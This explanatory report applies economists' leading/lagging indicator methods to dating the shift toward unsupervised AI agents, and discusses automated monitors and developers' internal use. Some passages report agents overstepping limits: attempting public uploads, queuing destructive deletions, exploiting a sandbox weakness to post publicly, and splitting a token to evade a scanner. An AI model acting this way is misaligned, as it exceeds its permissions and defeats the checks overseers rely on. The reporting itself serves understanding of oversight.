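# Leading and lagging indicators of AI agent autonomy

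## What counts as an unsupervised agent, and what makes an indicator leading or lagging

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages, editing files or making purchases, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text for a person to use. In 2025 and 2026, some companies moved from agents that stop for a person's approval at every step to agents whose work takes effect before anyone has checked it. Outsiders can observe this shift in product settings, insurance policies, court filings and similar evidence. Analysts can date this evidence and use it as indicators, much as economists use building permits and employment figures to follow the business cycle. A leading indicator regularly moves before the change of interest, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves after it. To apply these labels usefully, analysts first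 need to define the change and date it.

### Ways of supervising an agent

Supervision is closest when a person approves each action, with the software pausing for an answer before the agent writes a file or runs a command. A person can instead approve a plan, which the agent then carries out without further questions, or let the agent run, watch it, and interrupt when something looks wrong. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shift toward watching and interrupting, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's own usage study. A person can also review the result, either before it takes effect, while the finished work waits in a queue, or afterwards, from a log of what the agent did.

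Engineers often reduce all this to three phrases, and *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) gives their usual meanings. With a human in the loop, a person approves every consequential action before it runs. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the agent and steps in only on exceptions. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. The phrases are useful, but they don't clearly cover finished work that waits in a queue, an arrangement several companies use for their coding agents.

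In many products, the form of supervision is a setting. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run computing workflows under one of three settings. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the agent makes changes itself but needs the user's confirmation to submit a workflow or change anything outside the user's own project folders. (A stray write elsewhere could alter the agent's permission settings.) At "autopilot", the agent acts without confirmation.

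### The five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues (2025) present a widely used scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the user's remaining role. To illustrate the levels, they give the same agent, with the same model, tools and surroundings, the same request for a research report each time and vary only the user's role.

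| Level | User's role | What happens with the same request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarizes on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks, and can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which literature to pursue; the user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over |
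| 4 | Approver | The agent comes back only for log-ins, an access key and a yes to the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers the report; the user can read its logs and press an emergency off switch |

The agent's ability is the same in every row. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can operate at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can operate at a high level on a narrow task.

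The test they propose for measuring autonomy blurs this separation somewhat. An evaluator runs the agent on benchmark tasks without help, then adds a little more user involvement each round until the agent reaches a set pass rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. An agent that passes alone gets level 5, even if its makers ship it with an approval prompt before every command. The test therefore measures how little supervision an agent needs, while the levels describe how much it gets. Only the supervision agents get is useful for dating a shift in practice, and capability benchmarks don't measure that.

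*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale to grade agents that companies build for themselves. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used it in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* to rate 30 prominent agents. They placed browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at level 1 or 2 while a customer was designing an agent, but often at levels 3 to 5 once the agent was in service, when an incoming email or a changed database entry could trigger it without human involvement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), however, states that fully autonomous agents are not in operation. The two works evidently define full autonomy differently. Such a wide disagreement is a good reason to count actions, which have dates and effects, rather than classify whole agents.

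### Unsupervised operation

An agent operates unsupervised when its consequential actions take effect without a person approving or reviewing them first. A consequential action is one that affects other people, money, data or live systems and is hard to undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), grades twelve classes of action by how hard they are to undo. The lowest classes are reading and computing, followed by drafts and internal notes, which a firm can easily reverse. Messages to customers, which are hard to take back, rank higher, and payments, regulatory filings and changes to access rights are graded as irreversible. Consequential actions fall mostly in these higher classes. An agent that only reads and summarizes all night with nobody watching is therefore not operating unsupervised in this sense, whatever its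 level.

The definition is clear for most forms of supervision. Approving each action counts, as does reviewing a result before it takes effect. Reviewing it afterwards does not count, and neither does watching the agent, unless the software holds an action long enough for the watcher to look at it first, because interrupting an agent usually stops only its later actions. This is stricter than everyday usage. Approving a plan covers only the actions it spelled out, so a person who agreed to "tidy the database" has not approved deleting a particular table.

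Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and that they return finished pull requests for review by morning. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code that takes effect only when someone merges it. The agent may have worked for hours without asking anything, but the merge counts as supervised because a person reviews the change before that consequential step.

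An agent may also take actions that its finished work doesn't show. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another session, Claude queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A person who reviewed only the finished code would not have seen either action in time to stop it. A single night's work can therefore include both supervised and unsupervised actions, so each action has to be counted separately.

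A classifier, a separate program that checks each action before it runs, stopped Claude in both sessions. Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode. The classifier's review does not count as supervision under the definition, because the actions it allows take effect before any person has seen them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and actions the user then approves count as supervised again.

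The definition is about whether a person takes part, even though the program may do the job better than a person. In Anthropic's own trial, the program caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, which bears on whether the arrangement is safe. Other sources are looser about whether a person must take part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists AI-assisted oversight among the forms of human oversight. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent that seeks approval only from a second agent can be at their level 4 even though no human approves anything.

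The hardest case to classify is a person who approves every prompt without reading it. This is probably common, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Hsu and colleagues would classify a deployment by how its reviewers behave. They place it in their tier for human approval of every material action only if the logs show reviewers taking time, sometimes editing proposals and sometimes rejecting them. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, they move the deployment up to the next tier, for agents that handle a whole task and call on a person when unsure. They also suggest planting harmless but wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch.

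Unread approvals count as supervised when dating the shift to unsupervised agents. Outsiders rarely see approval logs, so nobody outside the company could check a date that depended on how carefully its staff read their screens. A person who clicks by reflex can also still refuse, which is no longer possible once the prompt is gone. There is still a strong case for treating these approvals as unsupervised, since a click that nobody thinks about offers little protection, so anyone who has the logs should report them as a separate share. Counting them as supervised also means that when a company replaces reflexive approval with automated review, the count of unsupervised actions jumps, though the protection that people were providing may hardly have changed.

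### The reference event

A reference event is the dated change that an indicator leads or lags. For agent autonomy, it is the first month in which more than half of the consequential agent actions in a named sector take effect with no person approving or reviewing them first. The threshold of one half is a convention that marks the point at which unsupervised action becomes the normal case.

Suppose agents in retail banking take 1,000 consequential actions in a month, and staff approve 400 of them and review another 150 before they take effect. The other 450, or 45%, are unsupervised. The next month, one bank adds an agent that sends 200 notices to customers on its own. The unsupervised share rises to 650 out of 1,200, or 54%, and the event has occurred, even though nobody has stopped supervising an agent. The total number of actions therefore needs to be reported alongside the share.

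No public series measures this share for any sector. Staufer and colleagues used public documents, demos and correspondence with developers to record product features, but did not count actions. For many business agents, they could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* comes a little closer by examining a public corpus of "loops", written specifications that replace step-by-step prompting of a coding agent. It finds human approval in 36% of them, concentrated where actions are destructive, financial, external or in live production. But some loops may run once and others ten thousand times, so the figure is weak evidence about the share of actions. Firms that deploy agents are better placed to count, but Hsu and colleagues note that even deploying teams do not always fully measure their agents' reach. Anyone who wants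 to date the event therefore has to use proxies.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists have used proxies of this kind since the 1930s. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, which the business research group published in 2001, sorts economic series by when they turn relative to the business cycle:

- Housing permits are a leading indicator. A builder needs the permit before the crew can start, so permits tend to fall before construction work does.
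- Employment is a coincident indicator, because it is part of what people mean by the state of the economy.
- The average duration of unemployment is a lagging indicator. Early in a recovery employers tend to hire people who lost their jobs recently, and those who remain out of work keep the average high.

These are tendencies, and the timing varies a good deal. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Continued to Decline in December* (2026) puts the typical lead of its composite leading index at around seven months, while the older handbook records leads of eight to 20 months before downturns and one to ten months before recoveries. Payroll employment is a coincident indicator, but the encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* notes that after the recession that ended in November 2001, it did not reach its low until August 2003. A leading indicator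 can also signal an event that never comes, and the Conference Board's *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project* calls such false signals "inevitable".

Whether an indicator is leading or lagging also depends on the event, because a series that lags one turning point can help anticipate the next. Several lagging series measure costs, such as interest rates and unit labor costs, and a sharp rise in them late in an expansion often comes before a downturn. The Conference Board found that the ratio of its coincident index to its lagging index turned eight to 11 months ahead of the business-cycle peaks between 1970 and 1990.

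The same could be true of insurance for agents. Suppose an insurer adds an exclusion, wording that removes AI losses from a policy, a year after a few early adopters have let their agents run unsupervised. The exclusion lags use at those firms. At a more cautious company, whose board will not allow unsupervised agents until some policy expressly covers the losses, the same exclusion comes before use, perhaps by years, and may help delay it. A claim that exclusions lead or lag is therefore incomplete without the sector and firms it applies to, and it still needs to be tested against more than one event.

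Outsiders can find dates for six families of indicator:

- Developers' internal use is the extent to which companies that build agents let them act unsupervised on the companies' own work.
- Product defaults are the settings that a user gets without choosing them, such as whether an agent asks before it runs a command.
- Contracts allocate responsibility for what an agent does and sometimes require a person's approval for certain actions.
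- Insurance covers both exclusions and affirmative cover, which is wording that expressly insures AI losses.
- Incidents are events in which an agent's action caused harm or came close to it, and their number depends on exposure, the amount of agent activity in which something could go wrong.
- Legal cases are the claims, prosecutions and rulings in which someone has to answer for an agent's action.

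## How to test whether an indicator comes first

A claim that insurance exclusions lead the shift to unsupervised agents, or that lawsuits lag it, is a claim about dates. An analyst can test it in five steps:

1. Name the reference event, including the sector and the evidence that will date it.
2. Choose the level at which the indicator counts as a signal, and the longest acceptable wait for the event to follow, before looking at the data.
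3. Record when each signal and each event happened, and when outsiders could first know of it.
4. Compute the lead time in several cases, and report the median and the range.
5. Count the false signals, and also the misses, which are events that no signal preceded.

An analyst has to choose the level before seeing the data, because one who has already seen a series can nearly always find a level that it crossed at a convenient time. Economists developed most of this procedure to anticipate recessions and recoveries, and they have had almost ninety years to find its flaws.

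### How economists selected their indicators

During a sharp contraction of the US economy in the late 1930s, a public agency asked for help recognizing a recovery early. In response, Mitchell and Burns screened 487 monthly and quarterly series for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, and reported the results in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (1938).

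They first needed dates for past recoveries. They took contemporary opinion from trade and financial periodicals, checked it against the available statistics, and chose tentative months. They then revised these dates to fit the months around which the turns in individual series clustered. This gave them reference dates for 20 business cycles between 1855 and 1933.

Mitchell and Burns counted a series as leading if it had turned before the reference date in at least two-thirds of the recoveries it covered. They also kept series that lagged that often, and series that usually turned within three months of the date. They ended up with 71 series and singled out 21 as the most trustworthy.

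Even the best of these were irregular. The total debts of failing businesses began to fall before 13 of 14 recoveries, with an average lead of nine months, but individual turns ranged from 17 months before the reference date to six months after it. Leads could also disappear. Railroad purchases had once turned up well before recoveries, but by 1938 they no longer did. Mitchell and Burns therefore called their list a "registering device" rather than a forecasting machine, and they advised against trusting any single series.

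Mitchell and Burns point out that an error in a reference date changes the length of the leads but not the order in which the series turned. This is useful for studying agents, because the date of the reference event will probably stay uncertain for a long time. If an analyst dates the event in retail banking to June when it came in March, every lead is three months too long, but the order of the indicators is still correct.

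The error does affect which indicators are labeled "leading", so the rule for doubtful dates matters. When Mitchell and Burns could not decide between two turning points, they took the later one and acknowledged that this made leads more numerous. The event for agents is the *first* month in which the unsupervised share passes one half. If the share rises above one half, falls back and rises above it again, the event gets the earlier date, and more indicators will appear to lag.

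The method is also somewhat circular, since Mitchell and Burns used the series to adjust the dates and then judged the same series against those dates. One series among hundreds can hardly change a date, but the problem is more serious with only six families of agent indicator. An analyst who uses product defaults to date the event can't then test whether defaults lead it.

### Six criteria for a good indicator

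Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, turned these judgments into points. They gave each of 122 series up to 100 points on each of six criteria and took a weighted average. They classed a series as leading only if its median lead was at least two months and it led more often than chance would likely explain.

In Moore and Shiskin's worked example, new orders for durable goods scored 75 for economic significance, 72 for statistical adequacy, 88 for conformity, 84 for timing, 80 for currency and 60 for smoothness. The first four criteria carry a weight of 20% each and the last two 10% each, which gives a total of 78. The average series scored 62 and none reached 90. They admit that the weights are partly arbitrary, but researchers who use the scheme have to state their judgments, so others can dispute them.

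The table applies the criteria to an invented agent indicator. Each month, an analyst reads the documentation of 20 widely used agents and records the share that by default take consequential actions without asking.

| Criterion | What it asks | The share of agents that act without asking by default |
|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | Does the process have a known, important role in the cycle? | Strong. Users who change nothing get the default, so a new default changes what their agents do. |
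| Statistical adequacy | Do the figures measure the process well? | Mixed. The documentation is public, but a minor product counts as much as a popular one, and a customer's administrators may override the default. |
| Conformity | Does the series rise and fall with the cycle, without extra turns? | Unknown. A vendor that drops approval prompts and restores them after an accident adds an extra turn. |
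| Timing | Does it turn early, or late, with some consistency? | Unknown until analysts have dated the event in several sectors. |
| Currency | Do the figures appear promptly? | Strong, if vendors announce a change when they make it. |
| Smoothness | Does a change of direction usually mean something? | Weak. One product moves the share by five percentage points. |

The evidence on agents is thinnest on timing, and Moore and Shiskin show how misleading a short record can be. The unemployment rate of married men appeared to turn an average of 15 months before business peaks, but that average came from only two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. The much longer record for total unemployment suggested a typical lead closer to four months.

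They also give little weight to any indicator that lacks a key role in the business cycle, however well it has performed in the past. This rule is even more useful for indicators of agent autonomy, because with so few cases, some will fit the record by accident. A plausible account of why an indicator should come first is the main protection against choosing one of these.

### Occurrence dates and publication dates

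A signal's occurrence date is when something happened, and its publication date is when outsiders could first know of it. Suppose a software company stops reviewing its agents' code changes in January and mentions this in a blog post in June. An analyst who records only the June date will date the change five months too late. If the analyst records only January, it will seem that outsiders could have used the change to predict events in the spring, when nobody outside the company knew about it.

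Testing an indicator on revised data can make it look more predictive than it was, because the revisions include information that forecasters did not yet have. Economists found this with the US leading index. Earlier studies had tested the index on revised figures. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, instead tested whether it improved forecasts of industrial production using the figures available to forecasters in the 1970s and 1980s. The index helped substantially on the revised data, but on the original data it did not predict industrial production, as McGuckin and Ozyildirim put the result in a later Conference Board working paper.

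Revisions of this kind are routine. In October 2026, RISMedia's *Forward-Looking Indicators Stay Flat in September* (2026) reported that the Conference Board's coincident index rose 0.3% in September. A month later, RTTNews' *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Falls In October Amid Fewer Building Permits* (2026) gave the September rise as 0.1%. The September figure for the lagging index was revised up from 0.5% to 0.7%.

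Records of agents can be distorted in the same way. If the editors of an incident database add old cases as they learn of them, a copy downloaded today will show more incidents in early 2025 than anyone could have counted then. Analysts should therefore save dated copies and run their tests on those. Mitchell and Burns recommended much the same in 1938. They told readers to go back to the figures available six, four and two months before past turning points, and to count the recoveries they would have wrongly predicted. They added that a high score should itself arouse suspicion, because it is hard to forget what happened next.

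The reference event also has a publication date. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) placed the start of the pandemic recession at the peak of February 2020. The recession had already ended in April 2020, but the committee didn't announce that until 15 months after it ended, in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021). Economists need this long even with monthly statistics for the whole economy, so a prompt date is unlikely for the shift in agents, which has no public series.

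### The recession signal of 2022 to 2024

The leading index has also given false signals. Under the Conference Board's rule, described in *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024), the index signals a recession when its six-month rate of decline is steeper than 4.4% while most of its ten components are weakening.

The recession signal appeared in the summer of 2022. That December, the Conference Board was projecting that a recession would begin around the end of the year or in early 2023 (Ozyildirim, *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*, 2022). Early in 2023, it still described the index as signaling a recession within 12 months (The Conference Board, 2023). A year later, it expected output to shrink in the second and third quarters of 2024 (The Conference Board, *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December*, 2024).

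The Conference Board withdrew its recession signal in February 2024 because six of the ten components of its Leading Economic Index had improved over the previous half year. CUInsight's *Leading Economic Index no longer signals U.S. recession* reports that the index itself was still falling, for the 23rd month in a row.

No recession followed. The monthly series in YCharts' *NBER-based US Recession Indicators*, which marks recessions by NBER's dates, was still at zero in March 2026, and as of August 2026 the averages in NBER's own chronology still ended in 2020. The coincident index had given a better picture at the time. The Conference Board reported that it grew 1.0% over the six months to January 2024, while the leading index fell 3.0%.

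The signal was false because the Conference Board had predicted a recession within 12 months and none came. Without the deadline set in the second step of the procedure, someone could still defend the signal as early, since there will be another recession eventually.

The same rule gave a second signal in 2025. A downward revision of April's figure helped trigger it, according to Albany CEO's *The Conference Board Leading Economic Index for the US Inched Down* (2025), and by June it had lasted three months. This time the Conference Board declined to forecast a recession, according to Newnan CEO's *The Conference Board Leading Economic Index for the US Declined in June* (2025). The signal had ended by October, according to The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index for the US Declined in Both October and November*. The forecasters had evidently learned to discount their own rule. That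 is sensible, but their forecasts and the rule now need separate records.

A closer look at the data sometimes exposes a false signal. Building permits rose sharply across the US in the spring of 1929, which would normally have been a good sign. Mitchell and Burns found that the whole increase came from New York City, where builders were rushing to file plans before a new law restricted the height of apartment houses and hotels. Permits fell in the rest of the country. A burst of insurance exclusions just before a filing deadline could similarly mislead an analyst of AI agents, as could one large vendor changing the defaults of five products on the same day.

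### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, an analyst wants to know whether changes in contracts lead the shift to unsupervised agents. The signal is the month in which 30% of a sector's new contracts for agents no longer require a person's approval, and the reference event must follow within 18 months. The analyst has dates for three sectors where the event has occurred, and gets the contract data from a survey that comes out four months late.

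| Sector | Lead by occurrence date | Lead after the publication delay |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 12 months | 8 months |
| Retail | 7 months | 3 months |
| Logistics | 9 months | 5 months |
| Median | 9 months | 5 months |

The contracts lead by nine months, but anyone who relies on the survey has only five months of warning. Waiting another three months for a second survey to confirm the first leaves two. Moore and Shiskin subtracted delays in the same way for the rate at which manufacturers take on workers, which led a related series, job placements, by a median of four months. Smoothing out the rate's erratic movements took one month and late publication took another, so the usable lead was two months.

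In a fourth sector, health care, the signal appears but the event does not follow within 18 months. That signal was false, so three of the four signals were correct. There were no misses, because a signal came before each of the three events. A six-month-old signal in a fifth sector would not count either way until its 18 months were up.

This record is weak evidence, even though it looks good. If the indicator had an even chance of coming first in each sector, it would still come first in all three one time in eight. An indicator whose signals were right only half the time would get at least three out of four right in about 31% of trials. Under the scoring rules in Moore and Shiskin (1967), *Instructions for Assigning Scores to Indicators*, a series also gets no points for false signals if its extra turns exceed a quarter of the turning points it covers. This indicator would get none, because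 it had one false signal against three events, which is a third.

### First instances and thresholds

For many agent indicators, the easiest date to find is that of the first known case, such as the first lawsuit over an agent's purchase. A single early adopter can produce this first-instance date, so it is weak evidence about anyone else. It also depends on how many firms there are and how closely journalists follow them.

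The number of firms in an industry can by itself greatly affect when the first case appears. Suppose, in another invented case, that every firm in two industries has a 1% chance each month of letting its agents run unsupervised, and that no firm ever goes back. The first case will almost certainly appear in the first month in an industry of 1,000 firms, but will take more than ten months on average in an industry of ten. The larger industry would then seem to lead by most of a year, even though firms in both are changing at the same rate and half of them would typically have made the change after about 69 months in either industry.

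A threshold date, the date when cases of some kind passed a stated level, avoids most of this problem because the level is a share. It is harder to obtain because a share needs a denominator. For insurance exclusions, an analyst would have to know how many policies insurers wrote as well as how many contained an exclusion. For incidents or lawsuits, the right denominator is exposure, such as the number of purchases agents made. Ten lawsuits in a year is a much higher rate if agents made a million purchases than if they made a billion.

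The worst mistake is to compare the first instance of one kind of event with the date when another kind reaches a threshold. The first lawsuit over an agent may well come before the month in which half of all products stop asking for approval, but that does not make lawsuits a leading indicator. If the record contains only first instances, an analyst can compare them with each other, provided the result includes the caveat about numbers.

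### Indicators that cause the shift

Some indicators come early because they help cause the event. When a vendor changes a product default so that an agent no longer asks before sending a message, the agent takes more unsupervised actions from that day for every customer who keeps the default. A lawsuit mostly reflects a shift that has already begun, because a lawyer can file the claim only after an agent has acted and someone has suffered a loss.

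Anyone who wants to influence the shift toward agent autonomy, as well as predict it, needs to know whether an indicator helps cause the shift or only registers it. If a regulator required approval prompts by default, agents would probably take fewer unsupervised actions. If courts sealed all lawsuits over agents, the shift would continue, but outsiders would know less about it. The difference also affects how long an indicator can stay ahead of the shift. A default setting leads through a mechanism that an analyst can check, while an indicator that only registers the shift may lose its lead as soon as reporting habits change.

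Leading and lagging indicators are easy to confuse. A vendor may drop approval prompts by default because most customers had already turned them off, so the new default reflects a change in use and adds little to it. A better model could also lead the vendor to change the default and customers to relax their supervision at about the same time, without either change causing the other. The best check is to compare customers who received the new default with similar customers who did not, and see whose share of unsupervised actions rose. Lawsuits can also cause changes in autonomy, since a large judgment against one company may persuade others to bring back human approval.

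### Only one shift to study

The main objection to all this is that the shift to unsupervised agents doesn't recur the way business cycles do. Mitchell and Burns had 20 cycles to work with, but this shift has happened at most once, and no procedure can show from a single event that an indicator regularly comes first.

Sectors, products and firms can each cross the halfway mark in the shift to autonomy in a different month, so each can supply a test case. Economists have used a similar approach across countries. Klein and Moore's *The Leading Indicator Approach to Economic Forecasting* concentrated on data that had not been used to select the indicators, from the United States and nine other countries. An analyst of agents could likewise choose indicators using the sectors that shift first, such as software, and test them on the sectors that follow. A firm that restores human approval after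 an accident would also supply a case, because it marks a turn in the opposite direction, much as a recession does after an expansion.

The answer is only partial because these cases are not independent. If one vendor's release changes how agents work in banking, retail and logistics in the same month, the three sectors are closer to one case than to three, and an analyst should group them. The early sectors are also unusual. Programmers can test an agent's code before they use it, and few other occupations have such an easy way to check work, so a lead that holds in software may fail in medicine or law. For now, an analyst can fairly claim that an indicator came first in named cases, but would need to see it come first in later sectors too before calling it a leading indicator in the economists' sense.

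## Use of agents inside the companies that build them

Staff at the companies that build agents would probably be the first group to let them act without review. A developer has each model before its customers do. It needs no outside contract or insurance policy to use the model on its own work, and its engineers can repair many failures themselves. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven.

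### Reasons to expect an early signal

Developers get a head start with their own models. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff answered a poll about their output with Claude Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates Anthropic's announcement of the model to April. Because these dates give only the month, they don't show how many weeks the staff were ahead. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had produced a mathematical result in-house by about May 2026, and OpenAI was still restricting it to limited internal use in late July, so the company's head start was at least two months.

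These are gaps in access, however, and people who have a model may still check everything it does. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude was writing only a low single-digit percentage of the code merged at Anthropic when the company released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Nearly all of the later rise in that share came after outsiders could use the same tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that access to new models is only part of the explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping grew smoothly. If users had mainly been waiting for better models, these stretches should have jumped in length with each release. Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. A developer's staff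 can start building trust earlier, but doing so still takes time.

There is less evidence on outside contracts and insurers. By August 2026, auto mode, in which a program reviews the agent's actions, was the default for all of Anthropic's internal Claude Code use. When Anthropic changed the public default, enterprise customers got the change later so that their administrators had time to review it. These customers were slower partly because of their own sign-off procedures, which are a somewhat different obstacle from a contract or an insurance policy.

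A developer's agents can also affect outsiders. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a public benchmark only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to open a pull request on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it was running in, and then opened the request. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

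### What the published figures count

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled over the same period. Claude itself rated the sessions' difficulty and judged whether they had succeeded.

This average per session comes closer than any other public figure to showing how often a developer's staff step in. It would fall if engineers split each long job into two sessions, even if they supervised the work just as closely. It also excludes any review after the session, such as a colleague reading the finished code before merging it.

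Anthropic's internal default is more direct evidence about approval, because staff who keep it no longer approve each action. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A separate system examined activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, but only about 50 cases a week reached a person.

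People clearly did not approve a billion decisions one by one, but the figures don't show what share of consequential actions went unsupervised. Many of the decisions were probably harmless steps, such as reading a file, and staff may have reviewed the important ones in another way.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader measure of how much of the company's research and development (R&D) is done by AI. The prototype, called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

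Anthropic applied the scale to internal records such as Slack messages. Mint reports that Anthropic placed 26% of its AI R&D at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

The 26% is supervised work, because AL4 includes a supervisor by definition. The index could in principle reach 100% while people reviewed every consequential action. The absence of AL5 work, in turn, doesn't show that people review every consequential action. At AL5, an AI system has to identify a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. If an engineer tells an agent to fix a bug and the agent deploys its fix before anyone reads it, that is an unsupervised consequential action, but it falls short of AL5 because the engineer chose the problem. A company could therefore have no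 AL5 work even if more than half of its consequential actions were unsupervised.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge outcomes and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

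OpenAI's figure can't be compared with Anthropic's fall from 5.4 to 3.3, because OpenAI reports the share of tasks with an intervention, while Anthropic reports the average number of interventions per session. If staff at one company intervene three times in each of ten tasks, and staff at another intervene six times in each of five tasks but not in five others, both average three interventions per task. However, the share of tasks with an intervention is 100% at the first company and 50% at the second. OpenAI also counts only successful tasks of a certain length, whereas Anthropic's figure covers sessions in general.

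OpenAI also counts agent running time. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour day. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The ratio suggests looser supervision, because a person running several agents at once can hardly examine every step, but it doesn't measure supervision directly. Heavy users may also account for much of the agent time. The median member of the research organization, which includes managers and infrastructure staff, used more than $600 of AI computing a day at OpenAI's list prices, and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

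### Why AI-written code is not unreviewed code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The best-known figure about this work is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026. A widely shared post misstated this as 80% of the company's engineers having "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected the claim, since the figure measures code, not engineers.

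The share of code that agents write also doesn't measure how much of it people review. Suppose one company merges 1,000 changes in a month. Agents write 800 of them, but a person reads every change first, so none of the merges are unsupervised. At a second company, agents write only 100 of 1,000 changes but merge them without human review, so 10% of merges are unsupervised. The second company is further along in the shift to unsupervised agents, although its agents write far less of its code.

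Human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This implies that people were still reviewing code at that point.

The share of AI-written code may still be an early sign of pressure on review. HotHardware reports that by the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers spent the same total time on review, each line would get about an eighth as much review time. A company in this position can let finished work wait, assign more people to review, or let a program approve some changes. Only automated approval moves it toward unsupervised operation, so an analyst would need to know which option it chose.

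### A reversal at OpenAI

Internal use can also fall. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after staff found failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. One was the unauthorized pull request. In another, a scanner detected an authentication token, a credential that gives software access to a system, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments, which its program rejoined when it ran. OpenAI reports that the model's output explicitly described this as a way to get around the scanner.

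OpenAI built new evaluations from these incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on July 20.

The amount of work done with this model therefore fell and then partly recovered. Supervision probably became closer at the same time, because some decisions that would previously have gone through unseen now went to a person. An analyst who checked only before the pause and after the restoration would have found limited internal use both times and missed these changes.

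A pause on one model may also shift work to others. In August, OpenAI restricted its newer model Astra to more secure research environments because of its possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analyzed, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures cover training rather than agents' everyday work, but they are still a good reason to track total internal use alongside the use of any one model.

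Reversals help test whether internal use is a leading indicator. If it is, a company that tightens supervision of the agents its own staff use should later do the same for customers' agents, at least some of the time.

### When outsiders find out

The main internal figures appeared some time after the changes they describe:

| Figure | Period described | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per session at Anthropic | August to December 2025 | February 2026 |
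| Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Pause of OpenAI's long-running model | Undated, some weeks before July 20, 2026 | July 2026 |
| Tasks with an intervention at OpenAI | January to July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | February to August 2026 | September 2026 |

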